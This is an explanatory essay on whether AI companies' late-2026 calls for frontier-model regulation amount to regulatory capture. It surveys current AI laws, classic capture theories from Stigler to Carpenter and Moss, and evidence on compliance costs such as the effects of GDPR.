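# Regulatory Capture and Zero-Sum Politics in AI Regulation

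## What regulatory capture means, and how AI is regulated today

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers leads to policy that harms the public interest. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in 1971, and social scientists have since extended it well beyond the cases he had in mind. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), people have mostly used the term as an accusation. Executives have accused rival companies of it, and commentators on the left and the right have accused the same few companies for quite different reasons.

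The accusation came up again on 30 November 2026, when the leaders of several large AI companies asked, within hours of each other, for limits on their own work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave the most detail. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access to the company as an employee, and a limit on how fast companies may use AI systems to build better ones. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei also suggested giving the government the power to block training or releases. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and Demis Hassabis of Google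 DeepMind endorsed a British proposal for a global pact on human control.

Businesses usually fight limits of this kind rather than request them. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Sacks wrote that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that they do not work for the many small custom models that other businesses use.

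Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, had drawn similar replies from several directions. On the right, the columnist Erick Erickson pointed out in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) that the essay asks for audits but leaves out product liability, which would cost Anthropic more. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, described the companies' plans to coordinate as "cartelization" and suggested that the companies may want a slowdown more because of their heavy spending than for safety. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), grants that Amodei believes what he writes but still finds "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had already listed regulatory capture among the charges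 that Anthropic attracts when it argues for regulation.

### A test with two parts

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) offers a definition of regulatory capture that makes accusations of it easier to check. A policy outcome counts as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers.

A company can influence the law without causing a bad outcome. Suppose an AI company shows legislators how a thief could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the legislators respond by requiring companies to report such thefts. The company has shaped the law, but if the reports help the state prevent harm, the public has gained and lobbying has worked as it should. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, because companies know things about their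 systems that governments do not.

A policy can also be bad without industry influence. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department invoked export controls against Anthropic, which had to cut off access to the models it had just released. The department lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this style of rule-making less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Even if they are right and the order was a mistake, it would not count as capture without evidence that a rival company persuaded the department to issue it.

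Neither part of the test depends on motive, so a lot of the argument about Amodei is irrelevant to it. A sincere executive can persuade a legislature to pass a rule that shuts out competitors and protects nobody, and a rule requested purely out of self-interest can still benefit the public. Karpf can therefore consistently hold that the concern is real but the proposals are still self-serving.

The test requires a policy outcome and evidence of what caused it. If a legislature already wanted to require audits, a company's support for audits did not change the outcome. The requests of 30 November have so far produced no law, so they are at most an attempt at capture. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while lawmakers are still debating.

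### Rules that are too strict and rules that are too weak

An incumbent is a firm established in a market, and an entrant is a firm trying to get into it. Rent is income above what a competitive market would pay. For example, if competition would push the price of a service down to $10, but a rule that keeps entrants out lets the incumbent charge $12, the extra $2 is rent.

In entry-barrier capture, incumbents obtain strict rules that keep competitors out, which lets them earn rents. This is Stigler's version, and it is what Sacks and Erickson mean. In corrosive capture, a term from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, firms get rules weakened, delayed, left unenforced or blocked. The public loses in both cases, but large companies should ask for demanding rules under entry-barrier capture, while small companies complain, and should resist such rules under corrosive capture.

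There are signs of both. Amodei's request looks like the behaviour that entry-barrier capture predicts. Ramzanali and Lenhart relay a report that Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, which is what corrosive capture predicts. The consumer group Public Citizen also alleges corrosive behaviour, by the industry as a whole, in Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026). It accuses AI companies of blocking regulation and then warning the public about cyberattacks. Most of the policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 were also more worried about weak or absent rules than about overly strict ones.

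Critics of the AI companies agree that the companies are serving themselves, but disagree about how. Erickson fears that the federal government will do too much and hurt startups, while Karpf fears that it will let the industry supervise itself. Addressing one complaint can make the other worse. Dropping the audits would please Erickson, but the industry would then have even less supervision than Amodei has offered.

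A company's behaviour alone does not show which kind of capture is happening, or whether any is. A company may support a strict rule because it already does what the rule requires, so complying would cost it little and its rivals a lot. Karpf suspects Anthropic of this. But a company may also support a strict rule because it thinks the danger is real and would lose ground by slowing down alone. Amodei gives a reason of this kind, that only a law can guarantee that every company complies. Either motive would lead a company to support the rule publicly, so telling them apart requires looking at who pays for the rule and what it prevents.

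This is hard to do when the politics are zero-sum. A contest is zero-sum when whatever one side gains, the other loses. In zero-sum politics, each side treats any gain for another group as its own loss, whether or not that is true. Regulation is often not zero-sum. A rule that prevents a disaster leaves incumbents, entrants and everyone else better off, even if it costs the entrants somewhat more. Someone who judges each proposal only as a win for Anthropic or Meta will miss that shared gain.

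### The kinds of rule

AI regulation can range from requiring developers to publish a document to requiring them to ask permission before training a model, and the risk of capture differs a lot across that range.

The lightest legal duty is disclosure, which requires a company to publish something, typically a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits the dangers of its models. The company remains free to decide what to build. Incident reporting adds a duty to tell the government when something goes wrong. New York's new law, the RAISE Act, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury. The reports go to the state, not the public. They are exempt from New York's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

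In an audit, an outsider checks whether the company's account is true. Amodei's embedded evaluators would be more intrusive, because they would work alongside the staff and see how the company trains a model as well as the finished product. In delegated oversight, private bodies carry out such checks in place of a government. Their reliability depends heavily on who pays the checkers and whether they can be fired.

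Licensing and premarket approval both require permission in advance, and people often confuse them. Licensing forbids an activity to anyone without government permission, so a company without a licence could not train a large model. Premarket approval applies to the product. Anyone may build it, but a regulator must review the evidence and approve it before release. Mandatory testing before release, which several people have proposed for the United States, becomes premarket approval only if a failed test can stop the release. Amodei's suggestion that government be able to block training or releases has elements of both licensing and premarket approval. Altman and Brockman want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability, which is close to premarket approval, though someone would still have to decide who judges the proof.

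Under liability, by contrast, a company releases what it likes and pays for any harm afterwards. Erickson prefers liability to audits because it is fairer between large and small firms. An audit costs roughly the same for any firm, while liability grows with a product's effects. This is a good argument for ordinary harms, but it is weaker for the very large ones that frontier developers say they worry about, because a court cannot collect more than the company owns, and damages paid after a catastrophe do not undo it.

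Finally, companies make voluntary commitments to each other or to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking them. One example is the accord that the large AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026.

Many AI rules also apply only above a certain threshold of computing power, revenue or users. These thresholds matter to the charge that regulation creates barriers to entry, because a rule that exempts startups cannot burden them directly. How much a threshold protects startups depends on its design. The RAISE Act covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and it puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A small company that trained a model of that size would still have to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but not register with the state or publish a safety framework. Erickson has in mind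 a federal approval process that depends on model size alone. Under that process, a startup with one very large model and hardly any revenue would face the same requirements as Anthropic.

### What is in force in December 2026

The European Union, California and China have AI rules in force. New York and Illinois have laws that take effect in 2027. The US Congress has passed no general law on AI.

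The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these. It bans some uses, sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

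The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is an amendment that postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI. It moved the rules for uses such as hiring and credit to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside already regulated products to 2 August 2028. The amendment is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported. Corrosive capture would produce a delay like this, but late technical standards are another explanation. The European standards bodies were supposed to deliver the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, then by August 2025, and missed both dates. The first standard came out in October 2026. To call the delay capture, one would have to show that companies caused or prolonged it, and that the public is worse off than it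 would have been under rules without standards.

In the United States, the states have moved first. California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). It requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026), although its registration portal opened on 10 November and some news coverage that month described the law as already in effect. Illinois's SB 315, which also starts in 2027, goes further by requiring frontier developers to hire independent auditors. California will soon start designating and overseeing private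 organisations that verify AI risks.

There is much less AI regulation at the federal level. President Biden issued an executive order on AI oversight in 2023, and Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office. Trump has also led the opposition to the companies' recent requests for regulation, dismissing efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). General laws still apply to AI companies, and Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could enforce them much harder. It is not obvious whether the lack of a federal AI law counts as corrosive capture. Industry lobbying may have helped to prevent one, but Congress may also have trouble passing laws in general, since its own members complain that it cannot pass a budget.

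China has regulated generative AI services offered to the public since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. Providers whose services could shape public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. These requirements are closer to premarket approval than anything in the American state laws. Since 1 September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content.

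### Whose public interest?

Any judgement about capture depends on what "the public interest" means, and there is no settled definition. In 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues asked experts which goals the regulation of general-purpose AI should serve in the public interest. Even though none of the experts worked for a company that develops such models, they named 14 goals: preventing harm, beneficial use, community empowerment, transparency, accountability, fairness and equity, innovation, resilience, the protection of rights, competitiveness, economic security, legal certainty, privacy and security. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

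These goals conflict in existing laws. New York keeps incident reports from the public, which people who care most about transparency and accountability will see as a favour to the companies. Those more concerned with security may consider it a sensible precaution, since a detailed account of how a model escaped control could help people who want to cause harm. The $500 million revenue threshold creates a similar conflict. It helps competition and innovation by sparing small firms, but safety advocates have long argued that small models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

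A few outcomes are bad on almost any view. Wei and colleagues find that the research literature mostly cites catastrophic accidents, financial downturns and monopolies. Preventing one of these can make another more likely, because a rule might reduce the risk of a catastrophe but also leave the market with three companies. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, such a rule is capture only if it "unjustly prioritizes private interests over public ones". That judgment depends largely on the word "unjustly", which people who rank the 14 goals differently will apply differently.

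## Why a regulated industry can win control of its regulator

Even if everyone agreed on what AI regulation should achieve, the rules could still serve the industry, because the people who lose from a bad rule often have less reason to fight it than the people who gain have to support it. Economists and political scientists developed this argument from the 1960s onwards, with truckers, oil refiners and airlines in mind. People who accuse AI companies of capture usually rely on some version of it.

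### Three firms against 100 million people

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups tend to beat large ones in politics. Suppose a rule would take $3 from each of 100 million people and give $100 million to each of three firms. The rule has no chance of passing without lobbying, but a $10 million campaign would give it a 50% chance. Each firm could then expect to gain $50 million from the campaign, so any one of them would pay for all of it if the other two gave nothing.

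A person who stands to lose $3 has much less reason to oppose the rule. She would have to find out that it exists, work out what it costs her and learn which politicians support it. That takes more than $3 worth of her time, so she will probably never hear of it. Even if she does, she has a reason to leave the opposition to others, because if they defeat the rule, she saves her $3 whether or not she helped. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Suppose a $10 million counter-campaign would cut the rule's chances of passing from 50% to zero, with each dollar reducing them by the same amount. If she gave $3, her expected saving would be less than a ten-thousandth of a cent.

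The two sides have the same amount of money at stake, so the firms win only because their stake is concentrated. They could win even if the rule were very wasteful. If it cost each person $6 and only half the money reached the firms, they would gain just as much, and hardly anyone else would notice the extra cost.

Large groups do sometimes organise, and Olson thought they mostly do it by selling their members something besides lobbying. His example, which Econlib recounts, was the Illinois Farm Bureau. It offered farmers cheap car insurance, and the income helped pay for lobbying.

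Only a few firms build the most capable AI models, as Dean Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, so they are a small group of the kind Olson had in mind. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) applies Olson's argument to these firms and concludes that companies like Google and Facebook will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them. Olson's argument shows that the firms will find it worthwhile to organise, but not that they will agree on what to seek, and Amodei and Zuckerberg apparently want different things.

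### What an industry wants from the state

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their own regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. He considered burdensome rules, such as special taxes on whiskey and playing cards, to be exceptions.

Powerful industries often ask the government for controls rather than money. Stigler's example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost Americans $5 billion a year or more. The oil industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But new refiners would have claimed a share of any cash subsidy, so the existing ones preferred the quota.

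Apart from subsidies, Stigler listed three favours an industry may want from the state. The first is control over who may enter the market. He expected every industry with enough political power to seek this. In American interstate trucking, where firms needed a federal certificate, the number of licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, even though the freight they hauled grew enormously. Second, an industry may want the state to hold back substitutes and encourage complements. Butter producers, for example, would like it to suppress margarine and promote bread. Third, firms that have shut out newcomers may still undercut each other, so they may want a regulator to fix prices.

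Some AI proposals would grant favours of this kind. Requiring a licence to train large models would control entry. Restricting models that anyone can download would hold back a substitute for the models that companies sell access to. Both proposals could also have good safety reasons, so a match with Stigler's list is only a reason to look closer.

Politicians grant these favours because parties need votes and resources, and an industry can supply both. Voters choose only every few years, and each candidate stands for many positions, so few voters will desert a representative over an oil quota, but the oil industry will. Stigler therefore thought that economists who criticised the federal railway regulator for favouring railways might as well criticise a grocery chain for selling groceries.

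Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking freight from the railways, mainly on short journeys. If railways influenced the limits, states with short average rail hauls should have had stricter ones. He also expected looser limits where farms had many trucks and where more of the roads had a good surface.

The data mostly fitted. For four-wheel trucks, each extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher, and the three factors together accounted for half of the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks, they accounted for only a quarter, and the effect of road quality could not be distinguished from chance. The limits in Texas and Louisiana are more striking. Both states let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if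 it served two or more and so competed with the train.

These results suggest that the railways influenced the weight limits but did not dictate them, which is a weaker claim than the one Stigler started with. Road damage concerns the general public, and states with poor roads set stricter limits for four-wheel trucks. Farmers wanted heavy trucks, and states allowed them where farmers had enough trucks for the limits to matter to them.

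Stigler's other test gave his theory weaker support. He expected larger and more urban occupations to win licensing laws earlier, because they have more votes and can organise more easily. He estimated 22 effects across 11 occupations, from barbers to dentists. Only nine were statistically significant, though all nine were in the direction he expected. He admitted that the data were crude, and a critique in ProMarket adds that he ran only the most basic regressions and no robustness checks.

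### Why the industry gets only part of what it wants

In Stigler's theory, one group wins and taxes everyone else. His colleague Sam Peltzman formalized the theory mathematically in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) and found that the winner should rarely get everything.

Peltzman's regulator sets the price of a product to win as much political support as possible. He wrote support as M(p, π), where p is the price and π is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers get angry, and grows with profit, because the industry is grateful. Profit is zero at the competitive price, rises with the price until it peaks at the price a monopolist would choose, and then falls as customers stop buying the product.

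The regulator should keep raising the price until the support gained from the industry just equals the support lost among consumers:

M_π × (dπ/dp) = −M_p

Here M_π is the support that an extra dollar of profit brings, dπ/dp is the extra profit from a slightly higher price, and −M_p is the support lost because of the higher price. The right-hand side is positive as long as consumers mind higher prices at all, so the left-hand side must be positive too. This means profit would still grow if the price rose. Profit peaks at the monopoly price, so the regulator must set a price below it.

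In a hypothetical market, a product costs $10 to make, and people buy 30 − p million units at a price of p dollars. Each million dollars of profit adds one point to the regulator's support, and consumer anger subtracts points equal to the square of the overcharge (the price minus $10).

| Price | Industry profit ($ million) | Support lost among consumers | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (competitive) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
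| $14 | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| $15 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| $16 | 84 | 36 | 48 |
| $20 (monopoly) | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The regulator picks $15. The industry profits at that price, but it would have earned a third more at the monopoly price. If consumers were three times as angry at every price, the regulator would pick $12.50. The price reaches the monopoly level only if consumers don't react at all, and it stays at the competitive level only if extra profit wins the regulator too little support to make up for consumers' anger.

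So capture should normally be partial. The degree of capture depends on the shape of M, which nobody has measured, and Peltzman admitted that his analysis alone could not show whether the chosen price is far from either end. The same reasoning applies beyond prices. If p stands for how lax a safety test is, a regulator under pressure from AI companies would weaken the test somewhat and stop when voters started to care.

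Peltzman also showed that a clever regulator divides the groups. It can give some consumers a special low price, or put a burden on some producers, if that wins enough support. Stigler had noticed something similar in the oil quotas. The smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8 percent. A legislature might exempt startups from an AI law to protect competition, but a captured legislature might also exempt them to keep them from opposing the law. The exemption alone is therefore weak evidence about whether companies captured the law.

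### Paying to keep a secret

Peltzman assumed that the regulator knows what it needs to know about the industry. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, final version 1991), the economists Laffont and Tirole attributed capture to what the government doesn't know.

Their model has a monopoly, a regulatory agency and a Congress that wants the best for the public. The firm's technology is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which. Congress needs the product, so it has to offer terms that even an inefficient firm would accept. An efficient firm can pretend to be inefficient and keep the difference between its payment and its lower costs as rent. The agency investigates and sometimes discovers which type the firm is. It can show Congress the proof or claim to have found nothing, but it cannot fake proof.

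If the agency discovers that the firm is efficient and tells Congress, the firm will lose its rent. The firm would pay up to the whole rent to keep the agency from telling Congress, but it will rarely pay in cash. Laffont and Tirole list other inducements: the hope of a later job with the industry, personal friendships, a promise not to criticise the agency in public, and campaign money for politicians who have power over the agency.

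Suppose the rent is $10 million, and the firm has to spend $2 to give officials something they value at $1. The most it can offer them is then worth $5 million to them, so Congress can keep the agency honest by paying it a $5 million bonus for the proof. In general, the bonus has to equal the rent divided by (1 + λ), where λ is the extra amount the firm must spend to give officials $1 of value (here, $1). The bonus can therefore be smaller when it is harder to pass favours to officials.

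Congress can also make the secret less valuable. The efficient firm's rent is largest when its contract lets it keep most of what it saves by cutting costs. Congress therefore moves towards reimbursing costs, which gives the firm less to gain from secrecy but also less reason to be efficient. The public is worse off even if no official ever accepts a favour, because the risk of capture has led to worse rules.

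Laffont and Tirole also found that pressure from opposing groups doesn't necessarily cancel out, as Peltzman's work might suggest. In one version of their model, the firm pollutes and nearby residents can organise. Like the firm, the residents benefit when Congress is ill-informed, because it then settles for less production and therefore less pollution. The better the residents organise, the more rent the firm earns. This odd result depends on the assumption that Congress cannot shut the firm down, but the reason for it is more general. A group in this model gets influence by having information hidden, so consumers who want the truth to come out have nothing to buy from the agency.

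An AI developer also knows things about its product that the government does not, although it might want to hide a dangerous capability rather than a low cost. If Laffont and Tirole are right, the officials who read New York's confidential incident reports will be more worth influencing than the legislators who vote on the law.

### Four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the economists had described one kind of politics well and neglected the others. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few people or on many. Here are his four types, each with an AI rule or proposal that seems to fit.

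| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics: the EU's copyright duties for developers of general-purpose models, which set publishers against AI companies | Entrepreneurial politics: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's safety duties for the largest models |
| **Many people pay a little** | Client politics: a licence to train models that only established firms could obtain | Majoritarian politics: the EU's rules for hiring software, which affect many employers and many job applicants |

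Olson's example of the three firms is a case of client politics, where capture should be easiest. In entrepreneurial politics, a law's opponents have the advantage, because the firms that would pay for it are organised and the people who would benefit are not. Such a law passes only if someone campaigns for it, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s, or if a disaster creates the public demand. The danger there is mostly corrosive capture, because the companies will still be around to press for exemptions and light enforcement after the public has moved on.

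Several AI proposals are hard to classify because people disagree about who benefits. Ball suggests that private bodies certify AI developers, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over what their users do. Someone who doubts the value of the certificates will see client politics, in which a few companies get valuable legal protection and everyone else goes uncompensated for harm. Ball expects certified companies to take more care than they do now, which would spread the benefit widely. Sacks and Amodei similarly disagree about who would benefit from Amodei's proposed law.

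A rule that at first burdens only a few large companies can also come to help protect them. Ball points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover many more models as the technology advances, and eventually smaller firms that may struggle to comply. A revenue threshold like New York's slows this shift.

### Where the theory does badly

By 1980, not long after Stigler published his theory, Congress had removed much of the control over entry and prices in airlines and trucking, two of his main examples. If the truckers had acquired their regulation, it's hard to see why they couldn't keep it. Peltzman's model doesn't obviously explain the deregulation of airlines either, because it implies that growing demand makes an industry more attractive to regulate, and demand for air travel had been growing for decades.

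Safety and environmental law is the other problem for the theory. Around 1970, Congress passed a strong Clean Air Act and a law creating a federal agency for workplace safety. Clean air benefits almost everyone a little and costs a few industries a lot, so by Olson's logic the industries should have won. Wilson's entrepreneurs are a reasonable explanation for why they didn't, but including them makes the theory less able to predict outcomes, since nobody can say in advance when one will appear.

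Some economists replied that these laws were examples of capture after all. Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that workplace and environmental rules weighed more heavily on small firms and on industries in Southern states, and concluded that regulation had become a way to hurt business rivals. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply. He presumed that they now valued the cost of compliance because it deterred newcomers.

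*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) uses both studies as examples of jumping to conclusions. Any rule with a large fixed cost will hurt small firms more, even if nobody intended it to. The textile firms may have gone quiet because American laws are hard to change or because the public liked the standard. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Richard Posner (1974) thought the economists' theory was the most promising one available, but he found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence for it.

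### What it would take to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss trace the underlying mistake to Stigler, who advised researchers to deduce a law's true purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll explained that this is dangerous because every regulation moves income around, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, Carpenter adds that an agency's decisions can match what an industry wants without capture, for example because the public wants the same thing.

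Carpenter and Moss therefore ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. State what the public interest is in the case at hand, specifically enough that someone could show the statement to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

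Carpenter and Moss's definition is stricter than the two-part test of Wei and colleagues because it requires the industry to push policy away from the public interest knowingly. If an executive wins a useless rule that shuts out competitors but sincerely believes it serves the public, only the two-part test could count that as capture. The two-part test seems better for judging whether a law is good, since a useless rule does the same damage whatever the executive believed. The stricter definition is better for judging an accusation against a company.

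Very few cases meet the stricter standard. Carpenter and Moss think American airline regulation probably comes closest, but even there they find proof of the industry's role "elusive". They concede that their standard will miss some real capture, but think false accusations are currently the more common error.

They also want accusers to say how bad the capture is. They call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system, and weak when industry influence makes the regulation worse but the public still gains from it. Peltzman's model suggests that influence will usually be partial, and Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is common. If so, showing that Anthropic or OpenAI bent a safety law in its own favour would be a reason to fix the law but not, by itself, to repeal it.

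Carpenter and Moss also guess that when an industry lobbies as one, corrosive capture, which weakens rules, is the more likely kind. Firms can easily unite behind weaker rules because all of them save money, but stricter rules that keep out competitors divide an industry because some of its own members lose. AI companies don't always lobby together, and when they disagree, a company's rivals may supply much of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

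## How the cost of compliance falls on large and small firms

David Sacks complained that the requirements in Amodei's plan are fixed costs, which stay the same however much a company sells. If an AI law made every developer spend a hypothetical $5 million a year on auditors, lawyers and paperwork, compliance would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in annual revenue and 25% at one with $20 million. That 25% is more than most businesses earn in profit.

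A cost that grows in proportion to sales, such as a 1% levy on revenue, doesn't have this effect. Real rules usually impose both kinds of cost. Writing a safety framework costs about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion, while monitoring accounts for abuse costs more as the number of users grows.

Revenue can be a misleading measure of what AI start-ups can afford, because many rely on investors' money for years before they sell much. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and $1 billion in the bank could easily pay the $5 million compliance cost. Still, investors will subtract compliance costs from their expected returns, so high enough costs will deter some of them.

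### When a costly rule is worth having

An incumbent gains from a costly rule if the rule protects more of its profit from competition than it spends on complying. Suppose the company with $50 billion in revenue makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. The $5 million rule pays for itself if it stops newcomers from taking $25 million of the company's sales, or 0.05% of the total. If the rule cost the company $5 billion a year, it would have to protect half of the company's sales, and few rules could do that.

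Economists call the general strategy "raising rivals' costs". Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out smaller ones. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rivals stay in business, whereas predatory pricing takes losses now for uncertain profits later. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

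Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. If a rule makes each extra unit more expensive for the small firms to supply, they supply less, and the dominant firm can raise its price without selling less. It follows from the model that the price rises by about

ΔP = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × ε_s))

Here ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' cost per extra unit, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The terms ε and ε_s are elasticities. When the price rises by 1%, customers cut their purchases by ε% and the small firms expand their output by ε_s%. The dominant firm profits if ΔP is larger than the increase in its own average cost.

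For example, suppose the dominant firm has 80% of the market, ε is 1 and ε_s is 2. A rule that adds $7 to the small firms' cost per unit raises the price by $2, so the dominant firm gains as long as the rule adds less than $2 to its own cost per unit. If the dominant firm had half the market, it could raise the price by $3.50. A firm with hardly any competition has little to gain, because its rivals are too small to affect the price.

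An audit fee, by contrast, does not raise the cost of serving one more customer, so it changes prices only if it drives some firms out or keeps others from entering. Researchers therefore have to look at entry and exit to find out whether a fixed cost protects incumbents.

Salop and Scheffman also point out that customers can be better off despite a higher price if the rule makes them value the product more. A hospital might gladly pay more for a properly tested AI system.

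### What firms actually spend

In the United States, the smallest firms don't spend the largest share of their money on compliance, though they would if fixed costs were all that mattered. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated how much of each firm's wage bill pays for work that regulation requires. They scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then applied the scores to government survey data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. On their most conservative measure, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance.

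The share of wages spent on compliance was highest at firms with around 500 employees. It was 47% higher there than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest, so the largest firms' share was about a quarter higher than the smallest firms'. Trebbi and colleagues find that exemptions for small businesses help explain why the share rises at first. It falls again among large firms because they can hand the work to specialists and spread the cost.

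The study probably understates how much regulation holds back new firms. It covers only existing firms, so it leaves out businesses that were never started because of the rules. It also doesn't separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems to follow them, which new firms face.

*Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) uses machine learning to estimate the cost of US regulations from 1970 to 2018, and examines firms' performance rather than their compliance spending. Higher regulatory costs were associated with lower sales, employment and profitability at small firms, and with higher levels of all three at large firms. This is compatible with what Trebbi and colleagues found, because a small firm can spend a smaller share of its wage bill on compliance than a mid-sized firm and still lose business to a large one.

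### Europe's data protection law

The best evidence from the digital economy comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data and requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of global annual revenue, whichever is higher. The law has no general exemption for small companies, so it is a fair test of how a costly rule affects large and small firms when both must comply.

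Websites depend on outside vendors to sell advertisements, host videos and count visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used during 2018, browsing each site as if from France. One week after GDPR took effect, the sites' use of vendors had dropped by 15%. The sites were more likely to keep big vendors, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook accounted for most of the increase.

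Fixed costs may have had little to do with this. The websites chose which vendors to drop, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have favoured large vendors because they offered better products or lower legal risk. A rule can therefore help large firms by making their customers cautious, even if small firms can afford to comply. A bank choosing an AI supplier might be similarly cautious.

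By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels overall. Part of the effect persisted only in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Concentration there first rose by 25.3% and was still 6.3% above its old level at the end of the year. It's hard to say what strict enforcement would have done, because regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. Large fines later went to the biggest companies, including some whose market share the law had briefly raised. According to Johnson's later review, *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023), Amazon, Meta and Google had received the seven largest GDPR fines by September 2022.

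The effect on newcomers was larger in the market for phone apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the rate at which new ones appeared by 47.2%.

The apps that left had few users, so losing them probably did the public little harm. The apps that were never launched matter more. GDPR discouraged potential hits as well as unpopular apps, because developers could not reliably predict which would succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year or so fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run, consumers lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps, not counting the value of better privacy.

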